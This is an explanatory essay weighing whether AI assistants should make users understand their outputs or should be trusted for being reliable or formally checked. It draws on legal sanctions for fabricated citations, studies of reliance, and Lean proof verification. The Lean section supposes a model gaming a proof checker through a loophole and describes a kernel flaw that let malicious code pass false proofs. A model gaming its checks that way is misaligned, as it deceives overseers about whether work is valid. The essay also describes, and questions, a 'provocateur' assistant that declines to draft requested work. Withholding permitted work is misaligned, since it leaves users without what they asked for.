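# Should AI assistants help users understand an output well enough to defend it?

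## What it means to defend an AI output

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude draft memos, essays, code and legal filings for people who submit the work under their own names and must then answer for it to a manager, an examiner, a client or sometimes a court. Developers can train an assistant to favour work that its user can check and explain, or they can settle for work that looks finished. People disagree about how much the user's understanding should count in that choice. A *defensible output* is one whose user can say what it claims, why it holds, what it assumes and what would overturn it. *Polish* means fluency, structure and a confident tone, whether or not the content is right.

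### A memo about a price

A company sells 1,000 units of a product at $10. An employee asks an assistant whether to raise the price to $11, and the assistant writes a one-page memo recommending the increase on the ground that revenue will rise. Whether revenue rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −0.8, the 10% price increase reduces sales by 8%, to 920 units, and revenue rises from $10,000 to $10,120. If it is −1.2, sales fall by 12%, to 880 units, and revenue falls to $9,680.

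If *e* is the size of the elasticity, the new revenue is 11 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.1*e*), which exceeds $10,000 only when *e* is below the break-even point of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The usual textbook break-even point of 1 holds only for very small price changes. If *e* were 0.95, a company using the textbook figure would raise the price and lose $45 in revenue.

Suppose one version of the memo has headings, an executive summary and the figure of $10,120, but doesn't mention elasticity. Another version gives the same figure and adds that it assumes an elasticity of −0.8, and that the conclusion reverses if the elasticity is more negative than about −0.91. If the elasticity is −0.8, both memos are right, but the difference between them matters once the manager starts asking questions.

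| The manager asks | Employee with the polished memo | Employee with the memo that states its assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What do we gain? | $120 | $120 |
| Why would we lose only 80 sales? | No answer | An elasticity of −0.8, applied to a 10% rise |
| What would make this wrong? | No answer | Customers who react more strongly than −0.91 |
| What if we went to $12? | Has to ask the assistant again | 840 sales and $10,080, if −0.8 still holds |
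| Where does −0.8 come from? | Has never seen the number | Cannot say yet, but knows what to look for |

The last row matters because stating an assumption does not justify it. The second employee still has to find past sales data, or admit that nobody has any. Both memos also leave out some questions, such as the effect on profit. If each unit costs $6 to make, the higher price raises profit from $4,000 to $4,400 even at an elasticity of −1.2, where revenue falls. An employee who understands how the revenue figure is calculated could work this out by hand.

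### Knowing, checking, understanding and producing

The example separates four things that people often confuse. An employee can *know that the memo is correct* without understanding it, because the finance department checked it and said so. This is a respectable way to know something. Keil (2010) points out in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signal processing produces their results, and trust the specialists who understand it. But an employee who knows the memo is correct only in this way can just reply "finance checked it", and the manager would have to take the next question to finance.

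*Being able to check* the memo is a separate ability. The employee can multiply 920 by 11, or compare the forecast with what happened after the last price rise. The memo's *legibility* is how clear its reasoning is, and how easy to check, for a given reader. Checkability is the formal version, in which a verifier accepts correct solutions and cannot be fooled by wrong ones. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be checkable as well as correct. However, a check covers only what the memo includes. Every sum in the polished memo is correct, but the memo omits the elasticity that could undermine it.

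*Understanding why the memo holds* means being able to say what would happen if things were otherwise. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability rather than a feeling or state of mind. A person shows it by controlling a thing, predicting how it will behave, or explaining it, which for Ylikoski means answering questions about what would have been different under other conditions. The more of these questions a person can answer, and the more varied they are, the deeper the understanding. The manager's question about $12 is a small test of this ability.

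*Producing the memo unaided* would require the employee to think of elasticity, remember the formula and write the memo. Many people can follow an argument they could never have come up with. The reverse also happens, as when a student applies the formula by rote without knowing why it works.

To defend an output, a person needs to understand it and to have checked it enough to answer for the inputs its conclusion depends on. They don't need to be able to produce the work alone or be certain that it is correct. The employee can defend the memo while saying that the elasticity is a guess, as long as the recommendation to the manager includes the same warning.

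### Reasons for an output and accounts of the model

"Why does revenue go up?" and "why did the model write that revenue goes up?" are separate questions. The first is about prices and customers. The second is a question of *explainability*, or how the model arrived at an output, and its answer might involve the wording of the prompt or the documents in the training data. A manager deciding on a price mostly needs an answer to the first question, but an account of the model could still help her if it revealed, say, that the −0.8 figure came from a memo about a different product.

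According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), many studies test whether an explanation helps people understand the model, for instance by having them predict what it will do, while others test whether it helps people catch the model's errors or make better decisions. The paper adds that neither kind of test directly establishes whether people have understood the explanation itself. A useful property of the reasons given with an answer is *error verifiability*, or how well they let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

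Many models now write out some working before they answer, but this working may neither show how the model reached its answer nor give good reasons for it. The model generates the working as text, so it can leave out something that shaped the answer, or present a tidy route to a conclusion that the model reached in another way. The working can also be a poor argument for a correct answer. It may include attempts that the model later drops, introduce a figure such as −0.8 without support, or contain two mistakes that cancel out. A reader who wants to defend the conclusion has to judge whether the steps justify it, regardless of how the model produced them.

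Fluency makes that judgement harder. When a human expert explains clearly why a solution works, listeners usually infer that the expert understands the subject. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether that inference is safe for language models, which routinely generate explanations with the right vocabulary and a confident causal story. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, cite work by Biermann and colleagues that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", whose quality the buyer cannot observe directly. Users then rely on what they can observe, such as a professional interface, fluent language and a confident tone, all of which either version of the price memo could have.

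### Relying too much and too little

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the employee forwards the memo and the true elasticity is −1.2. *Underreliance* means rejecting AI output that is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, writing about automation in 1997, called these failures misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. An employee may distrust the memo and still send it because the meeting starts in ten minutes.

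Experimenters often use a narrower definition. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares a person's decision before and after the AI's advice, which gives four outcomes:

- The person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person holds firm (correct self-reliance).
- The person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches (overreliance).
- The person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches (correct AI reliance).
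- The person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person holds firm (incorrect self-reliance).

On this count, an employee who had no view of the price and forwarded a bad memo has not over-relied, but she has under the broader definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also gives. The broader definition suits assistants that write whole documents, since their users may never have formed their own opinion. Relying too little can also be the larger problem. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

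*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the source is on the matter at hand. An assistant may be excellent at arithmetic and poor at guessing how a company's customers behave, so a single level of trust in it will be wrong for one of those tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to lawyers, who have to understand a tool's limits, verify its work in proportion to the task and the tool, and review that work before relying on it. It proposes measuring appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

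An employee could score perfectly on both rates and still be unable to defend the outputs she relies on. If she forwards a correct memo without reading it, her decision to rely on it counts as correct, but she won't be able to answer when the manager asks about the 80 lost sales.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

She may also not expect this. People tend to think they understand a thing until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. Their participants first learned to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. According to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), participants then rated how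 well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They rated themselves again after writing the explanations, after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and after reading an expert's explanation.

Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped at every step and that participants were often shocked by how little they knew. Keil later wrote that people asked about something as simple as a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may name only one or two correct components. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate from two of the original studies that puts the drop at about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49), which is a moderate effect and does not imply total ignorance.

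General overconfidence does not explain the result well, because the drop depended on the kind of knowledge. It was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films than for mechanisms, and it was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Careless first ratings do not fully explain the drop either. In a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil report that warning people about the coming test reduced the drop, but a significant drop remained.

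They suspected four causes. People mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for what they already know. They understand what a part is for and assume they also understand the parts inside it. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't easily test themselves. And they rarely give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. At least the first cause could easily apply to a memo open on a screen. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests something similar, that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

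There is a serious objection to the reported size of the illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that the original instructions were ambiguous, and that people first rated how well they knew what a device does and only later how well they knew its inner workings. They asked 83 undergraduates to explain a zipper and a manual air pump. Some had rated their understanding under the original instructions, and others had been told to consider the physical and mechanical workings. The clearer wording shrank the illusion for the zipper and eliminated it for the air pump. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* illustrates the ambiguity with a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of short-range radio waves.

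So part of the illusion probably comes from people answering an easier question than the one the experimenter meant. But an employee who takes "do you understand this?" to mean "do you know what it recommends?" will sincerely say yes and be no better prepared to defend the memo when the manager asks about $12.

People disagree about what an assistant should do about this. Some think assistants should aim by default for outputs that their users can understand well enough to explain and defend. Others think people do better to rely on outputs that come from reliable systems or have passed an independent check, whether or not they understand them. Still others would let users decide, for each task, how much understanding is worth the effort.

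## The case for making users' understanding the default aim

Supporters of this default want assistants to leave users able to explain and defend their work, unless the user or the task gives a reason not to. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, makes one of the strongest statements of this view in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024). Sarkar observes that people increasingly leave the writing to software and spend their effort choosing, checking and combining what it produces. Sarkar concludes that all knowledge work now calls for explicit critical thinking, and that tools built to support it would turn technology "from a passive cognitive crutch into an active facilitator of thought".

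The view concerns a default, so it allows exceptions. Someone who asks an assistant to convert prices from euros to dollars probably only wants the converted prices. But someone who asks whether to raise a price will have to explain the answer to other people, and the assistant should prepare them to do so even if they don't ask. Four main arguments support this default.

### Whoever signs the work has to answer for it

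1. A person who submits work under their own name has to answer for it, and cannot pass that duty to an AI.
2. Answering for work means giving reasons for it when someone questions it, and putting it right when it is wrong.
3. People cannot reliably do either with work they do not understand.
4. So an assistant that writes work for someone to sign should, by default, help that person understand it.

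Courts enforce the first premise strictly. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin generally counts a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material. The database had reached 2,334 decisions by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

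In January 2026 a Delaware lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. The opposing lawyers found that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day he admitted that he had not verified the citations, and filed a corrected brief that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false statements. It still cited *Perconti* for a point about the financial interests of fiduciaries, although that case concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The judge, Will (2026), wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that a lawyer's signature certifies the filing to the court, and that lawyers cannot meet their duty to check it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The court later fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware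 Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

When a federal court asked an Ohio lawyer for copies of four cases from her brief, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases, because they did not exist. The court ordered her to pay $7,500, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the suspension was also for neglecting other clients, so it does not show how severely courts punish fake citations alone.

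Academic publishers also hold people responsible for AI output, but without fines. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. It bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for accuracy or integrity. In January 2026, the committee added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). That section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-generated content and ensuring that it is accurate. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, already held authors fully responsible for even the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced (COPE, 2023).

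However, accountability doesn't always require understanding. The Delaware rule requires lawyers to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which is a standard for checking. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in the integrity of the others' contributions. A surgeon can sign a paper without being able to derive the statistician's model. Simple tools can also catch the most notorious errors, and Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free lookup that shows whether a cited case exists. The problem may also be shrinking without lawyers understanding any more than they did. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and does not think there are that many cases, all things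 considered.

The reply is that a co-author can take questions. The surgeon can send questions about the model to the statistician, who understands it and has agreed to answer for it. If a chatbot wrote the analysis and the person who signed it doesn't understand it, nobody can do what the statistician does. Lookups also catch only one kind of mistake. A lookup would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists. Hicks notes that it takes a careful reading to find that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for, and a lawyer who knows the client and the case to spot a concession that hurts the client. She cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

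This reply seems right about the parts of a document that its conclusion depends on. It doesn't show that whoever signs it must understand the rest, such as a routine calculation that a specialist has already checked.

### Understanding is worth more than a correct answer taken on trust

Some philosophers value understanding even when nobody will ask questions. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether it is wrong to eat meat. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is, and she believes him. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor does not understand why. For Hills, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons are slightly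 different. Eleanor could not work out from her friend's answer whether she should also stop wearing leather.

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) argues that understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks. A person can know any number of unrelated facts, but understanding a subject means grasping how the facts fit together and explain one another.

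Catherine Elgin points out in *True Enough* (2017) that people often understand things through simplifications that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, and physicists use it successfully because they know when the difference doesn't matter. The price memo also contains a simplification, since it applies one elasticity to the whole price rise. An employee who takes the $10,120 on trust doesn't know about the simplification or when it would become a problem.

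Applied to assistants, the argument goes like this:

1. A person who accepts a correct answer on trust can know it without understanding it.
2. Understanding is worth having on top of that knowledge.
3. An assistant can usually supply what a person needs in order to understand an answer.
4. So by default it should.

This argument may support too broad a conclusion. Nobody's life goes worse because they don't understand how a currency conversion works. Hills herself contrasts moral questions with most others, on which she finds nothing wrong with taking an expert's word. Kvanvig and Elgin write mainly about inquiry, where understanding is the goal. An employee's goal may be just to finish a memo, and it is hard to see why her assistant should pursue understanding instead.

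A supporter can reply that ordinary work contains more judgement than it seems to. Suppose a manager asks an assistant which of two employees to lay off. The one who loses the job can reasonably ask why, and "the system recommended it" is not an acceptable answer. Hills's argument applies directly here, because she thinks moral understanding matters partly for justifying oneself to others. The price memo is less clear-cut. One memo hardly amounts to a subject, but someone who sets prices every month for a year could come to understand how the company's customers behave, or could end the year with twelve correct memos and no such understanding. (Whether relying on an assistant also erodes abilities that people already have is a question for experiments.)

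The argument applies to decisions that people owe each other reasons for, and to subjects that somebody wants or needs to learn. It gives almost no support for explaining a currency conversion, and a sensible default would omit explanations for such tasks.

### Someone else has to do the checking

1. Before people can safely act on a piece of work, somebody has to make sense of it and check it.
2. If the sender has not done this, the recipients have to.
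3. Recipients usually find it harder, because they didn't see the request or the sources, and several of them may end up doing the same work.
4. So an assistant should by default help the sender to do it first.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells workplace coaching, ran it with Stanford's Social Media Lab. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 full-time US employees surveyed said they had received workslop in the past month. They reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each incident. The researchers estimated that this cost $186 a month for each person affected, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000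 people. Among recipients, 42% said they now saw the sender as less trustworthy.

These figures deserve some caution. Recipients decided for themselves what counted as workslop and whether AI had written it, and nobody examined the documents. The survey did not compare workslop with bad work done without AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the finding that companies have a costly problem with how their staff work.

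Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile. Recipients of workslop said it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. At a wage of $45 an hour, $186 a month pays for a little over four hours, or about two incidents. If those incidents were 15.4% of what people received, they would receive only about 14 pieces of work a month, which seems low unless they were thinking only of substantial documents. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employees find workslop annoying and time-consuming, but weak evidence of how much it costs.

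Court records show this effort directly. In the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a lawyer's brief. She said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges then checked the summaries on three legal websites for every case the brief cited, and found none of the quotations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) calls this "tremendous effort" and orders the lawyer to pay $2,500. Elrod adds that false quotations from real cases are now a common form of the problem and are harder to recognise than fake cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges have complained that such errors distract them from the merits of the dispute.

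A critic could say that these are arguments against bad work, regardless of who understands it. A manager who receives a correct memo from an employee who never read it has lost nothing yet. Requiring the employee to understand the memo can also waste time. If she needs 40 minutes to understand what her manager, who knows the market, could check in five, the company is better off when the manager checks it.

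The first point overlooks how recipients learn which memos are correct. If careless memos look as polished as careful ones, a manager has to check every memo, including the good ones. A sender who understands her memo can save him much of that work by telling him where the weak point is. The second point is harder to answer. When there is one expert reader, leaving the checking to that reader may well take less work, provided that the sender admits she hasn't done it. The case for the sender understanding the document is much stronger when it goes to 30 people, or to a court that never agreed to check it.

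### People who know the assumptions can notice when they fail

1. Many conclusions hold only as long as certain assumptions do.
2. The person using the work is often the first to see that circumstances have changed.
3. She can connect the change to the work only if she knows what the work assumes.
4. So an assistant should by default make sure that she knows.

Suppose the manager approves the price increase in March, to take effect in June, based on an elasticity of −0.8. In May a competitor launches a similar product at $10. Customers who dislike the new price can now switch, so the elasticity might move to −1.5. Even if sales at the old price would have held steady, the increase would then cut them by 15%, to 850 units. Revenue would fall by $650, to $9,350, even though the recommendation was correct when the assistant wrote it.

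The employee with the polished memo may read about the competitor and not connect it with the price. The employee who knows about the elasticity has a good chance of making the connection, because the competitor affects the assumption her conclusion depends on. She can also check that assumption against sales. At $11, the company needs to sell 910 units to bring in at least $10,000. If it sells 870 in the first month and nothing else has changed, she knows that the increase is losing revenue and which number in the memo was wrong. In a real case, the Delaware lawyer tried to correct an error by deleting quotation marks, but correcting the statement of law would have required finding out what the cases held.

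Software might do this job better than the employee. A program can check the sales figures every day and raise an alarm if they fall below 910, whereas the employee may have forgotten the memo by May or left the company. This is a good objection, and supporters of the view have to concede part of it. The memo should still state its assumption, because somebody must write it down before a program can monitor it, but that does not show that the employee has to remember it.

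She still has to notice the changes that nobody listed. A program set to watch unit sales will not react to the competitor's announcement in May, and by the time sales fall the company will have lost some customers. A capable assistant with access to industry news might flag the launch, which would leave her even less to notice herself. For now the argument strongly supports stating assumptions openly, but its support for making sure the user has absorbed them is somewhat weaker.

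### An assistant that challenges its user

Sarkar wants to do more than attach assumptions to answers. The essay begins with a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replied that the general consensus was that Jefferson was complex and contradictory, a champion of democracy who owned hundreds of slaves. A fact-checker would have little to correct in that reply, but a historian would ask whose consensus it was, which sources those people used, and how other accounts differ.

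Sarkar's alternative is the AI "provocateur", which criticises the user's work, questions its assumptions and offers counterarguments. In the Jefferson conversation, it could have given the reader questions for evaluating the answer, or explained how much authority each source has. It could have replaced the paragraph with an argument map, a diagram that sets out the evidence for and against each claim. It could also have drawn attention to the reader's own position on nationalism and slavery. Sarkar also suggests word processors that link claims to evidence, and spreadsheets that prompt people to state the assumptions and limitations of their projections.

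In the pricing example, before doing any arithmetic, the assistant could ask the employee what happened to sales after the last price change, which would send her to the data needed to estimate elasticity. If she already had a draft, it could point out that the draft includes no reason for expecting 80 lost sales, and ask what she would tell a manager who expected to lose 120. It could then argue for staying at $10. It could also ask whether revenue is the right target, which would bring up the $6 unit cost and the effect on profit. This last question fits a distinction Sarkar borrows from the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, between correcting the temperature, as a thermostat does, and asking whether the temperature setting makes sense.

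Taken literally, this is more radical than a default of supporting understanding. Sarkar writes that a provocateur does not complete the report or draft the email, but the employee came to the assistant for a memo. The milder suggestion, that the assistant answer and add questions to help the user evaluate the answer, fits the default much better and would probably annoy fewer people.

Some evidence from classrooms suggests that questions of this kind can help. Sarkar cites work by Gavriel Salomon in which software that periodically put critical questions to students produced lasting improvements in their reading comprehension. But students are there to learn, and Sarkar warns that the results may not carry over to professionals, who have different needs and constraints. Sarkar also concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users, that designers still have to work out which provocations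 to show and how often, and that no benchmarks exist for such assistants. Some users will also find this approach paternalistic.

### What has to be true for the default to work

The case for a default depends on people misjudging their own understanding. If they judged it accurately, they would ask for an explanation whenever they needed one, and assistants could wait for the request. The studies of zippers and can openers give some reason to think people do misjudge it. But an employee about to present a memo to her manager has a stronger motive to test her understanding than a volunteer rating how well she understands a zipper, so she may judge it more accurately.

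The case also depends on assistants being able to improve understanding without taking too much of users' time, irritating them with unwanted questions, or losing too much accuracy in making outputs easier to follow. It would be even worse if explanations made the employee more confident in the −0.8 without helping her answer the manager's questions about where it came from.

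## The case for trusting reliable or independently checked outputs

People who reject this default can point out that nearly everyone relies on work they don't understand, and that much of this reliance is sensible. In their view, users need good reasons to trust an assistant's output. Understanding the output can provide those reasons, but so can a good track record, or a check by a person or program that had no part in producing it. If that is right, developers might help users more by making assistants accurate and arranging such checks than by training assistants to explain.

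### Relying on other people's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig defends this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer but, like most people, doesn't have the evidence for it himself. He has good reason to think that medical researchers have it, and he argues that this can make his belief rational. A layperson who worked everything out alone would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

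Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and none of the authors could have done the whole study alone. If knowing the result requires having all the evidence for it, no individual physicist knew it. Hardwig concludes that people can know things through evidence that only others have, or else the knowledge belongs to the group.

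The employee who tells her manager that "finance checked it" depends on her colleagues in much the same way, but an assistant's memo may not have been checked by anyone. Supporters of trust can reply that people don't always need reasons from a reliable source. People trust a thermometer, for example, because the manufacturer tested it against known temperatures. But then the case for trust depends on evidence of how often the assistant is right.

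### Trust that responds to reliability

Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* says people should be able to depend on trusted sources, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when they can't easily verify the information. For this to be appropriate, the source has to be reliable and people's trust has to be "suitably sensitive to this reliability". Anthropic also wants users' reliance to be of a kind they would endorse on reflection.

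Suppose two employees use the same assistant for price forecasts, and its forecasts are good. One compares them with actual sales every month, while her colleague forwards them unchecked. In June the company switches to a cheaper, less accurate model. She notices within a few months and stops relying on it, but he carries on. Until June they relied on the same reliable source and did equally well, but only her trust met the sensitivity condition, because her checks would reveal if the forecasts got worse.

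Most patients can't test their doctors like this, so they rely on exams, licences and malpractice suits instead. Askell and Carlsmith similarly write that healthy dependence on AI requires a particular "epistemic ecosystem". Anthropic sells an assistant, so it has a commercial interest in people depending on one. But this requirement is demanding, and a user who has never seen an assistant's error rate on her kind of task doesn't obviously meet it.

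### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians have one of the strongest substitutes for understanding an argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch he suspected there would be more errors.

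About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence for machine checking, because the three papers share one error and so amount to a single case, and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code.

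Lean's proof checking is better evidence. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof as code. A core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted. A sign error that a tired reader might miss makes the check fail. Later users can rely on the theorem without understanding its proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to buying a part off the shelf, since Lean also checks that later users apply the theorem correctly.

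The advantage grows with the length of the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean code. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Reading the Lean version at one line a second, without stopping, would take about 150 days.

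"Checked in Lean" can mean several things, however. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in this proof | The statement, the imported libraries and any extra axioms |
| Listing the axioms | Catches unfinished proofs and extra axioms further back | The statement and the honesty of the libraries' authors |
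| Replaying the stored proofs | Catches some ways of slipping in unchecked theorems | The statement, and that no library is cunningly malicious |
| Comparing with a trusted copy of the statement | Guards against code that changes what the statement means | The trusted copy, Lean's logic and kernel, and the comparison tool with its sandbox |

The manual recommends the strictest level only for high-risk cases, but it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. That caution seems reasonable, since a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit a loophole instead of finding a valid proof.

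In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the flaw worked even at the strictest level of checking. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Such an attack takes deliberate effort, so it gives little reason to doubt a proof written in good faith, but more reason to run several checkers on proofs that nobody has read.

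### Somebody still has to read the statement

The kernel can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

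A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because the failure to prove a false statement exposes the error. If someone formalised Fermat's Last Theorem only for *n* = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would accept a correct proof without indicating that nearly all of the theorem was missing.

In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the main result of paper 194 is a proposed proof by OpenAI's model of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that it had, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

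Reading the statement can also be hard work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no sign that any human has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the catalogue. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is decent evidence, because a wrong entry would probably make the catalogue false and so impossible to prove. But it means using the proof as evidence for the statement, when a reader would normally want to be sure of the statement first.

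Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Someone who relies on a machine-checked theorem can defend much of it. She can say what it claims, which definitions it assumes, and that a misstatement or a flaw in the proof checker's kernel would undermine it. If asked why the theorem holds, she can say only that every step passed the check. That is enough for an engineer who needs the result, but not for a mathematician who wants to adapt the argument to a new problem.

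### Proofs about software

Software has a similar check. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so people who use these libraries will not read the proofs.

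The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to find crashes. This testing covers only the inputs it tries. An input of just ten bytes can take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ values, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years. A proof can cover every input, and the new proofs do so for 239 of the project's test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, in a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, the programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

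Proofs that software won't crash under stated conditions give a much stronger guarantee than testing, but they don't show that the software does its job. An image library could meet this guarantee and still turn every photograph into a black rectangle. If a manager asks whether the software is safe, somebody has to know both what the proofs rule out and what they leave open.

### Testing a claim by small checks

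Most people who use an assistant have no formal proof to rely on and perhaps ten minutes to check an output. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, examine how such a person could test a claim she could not have produced herself. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. They use the model without further training, whereas other researchers train models to produce work that a weaker verifier can check.

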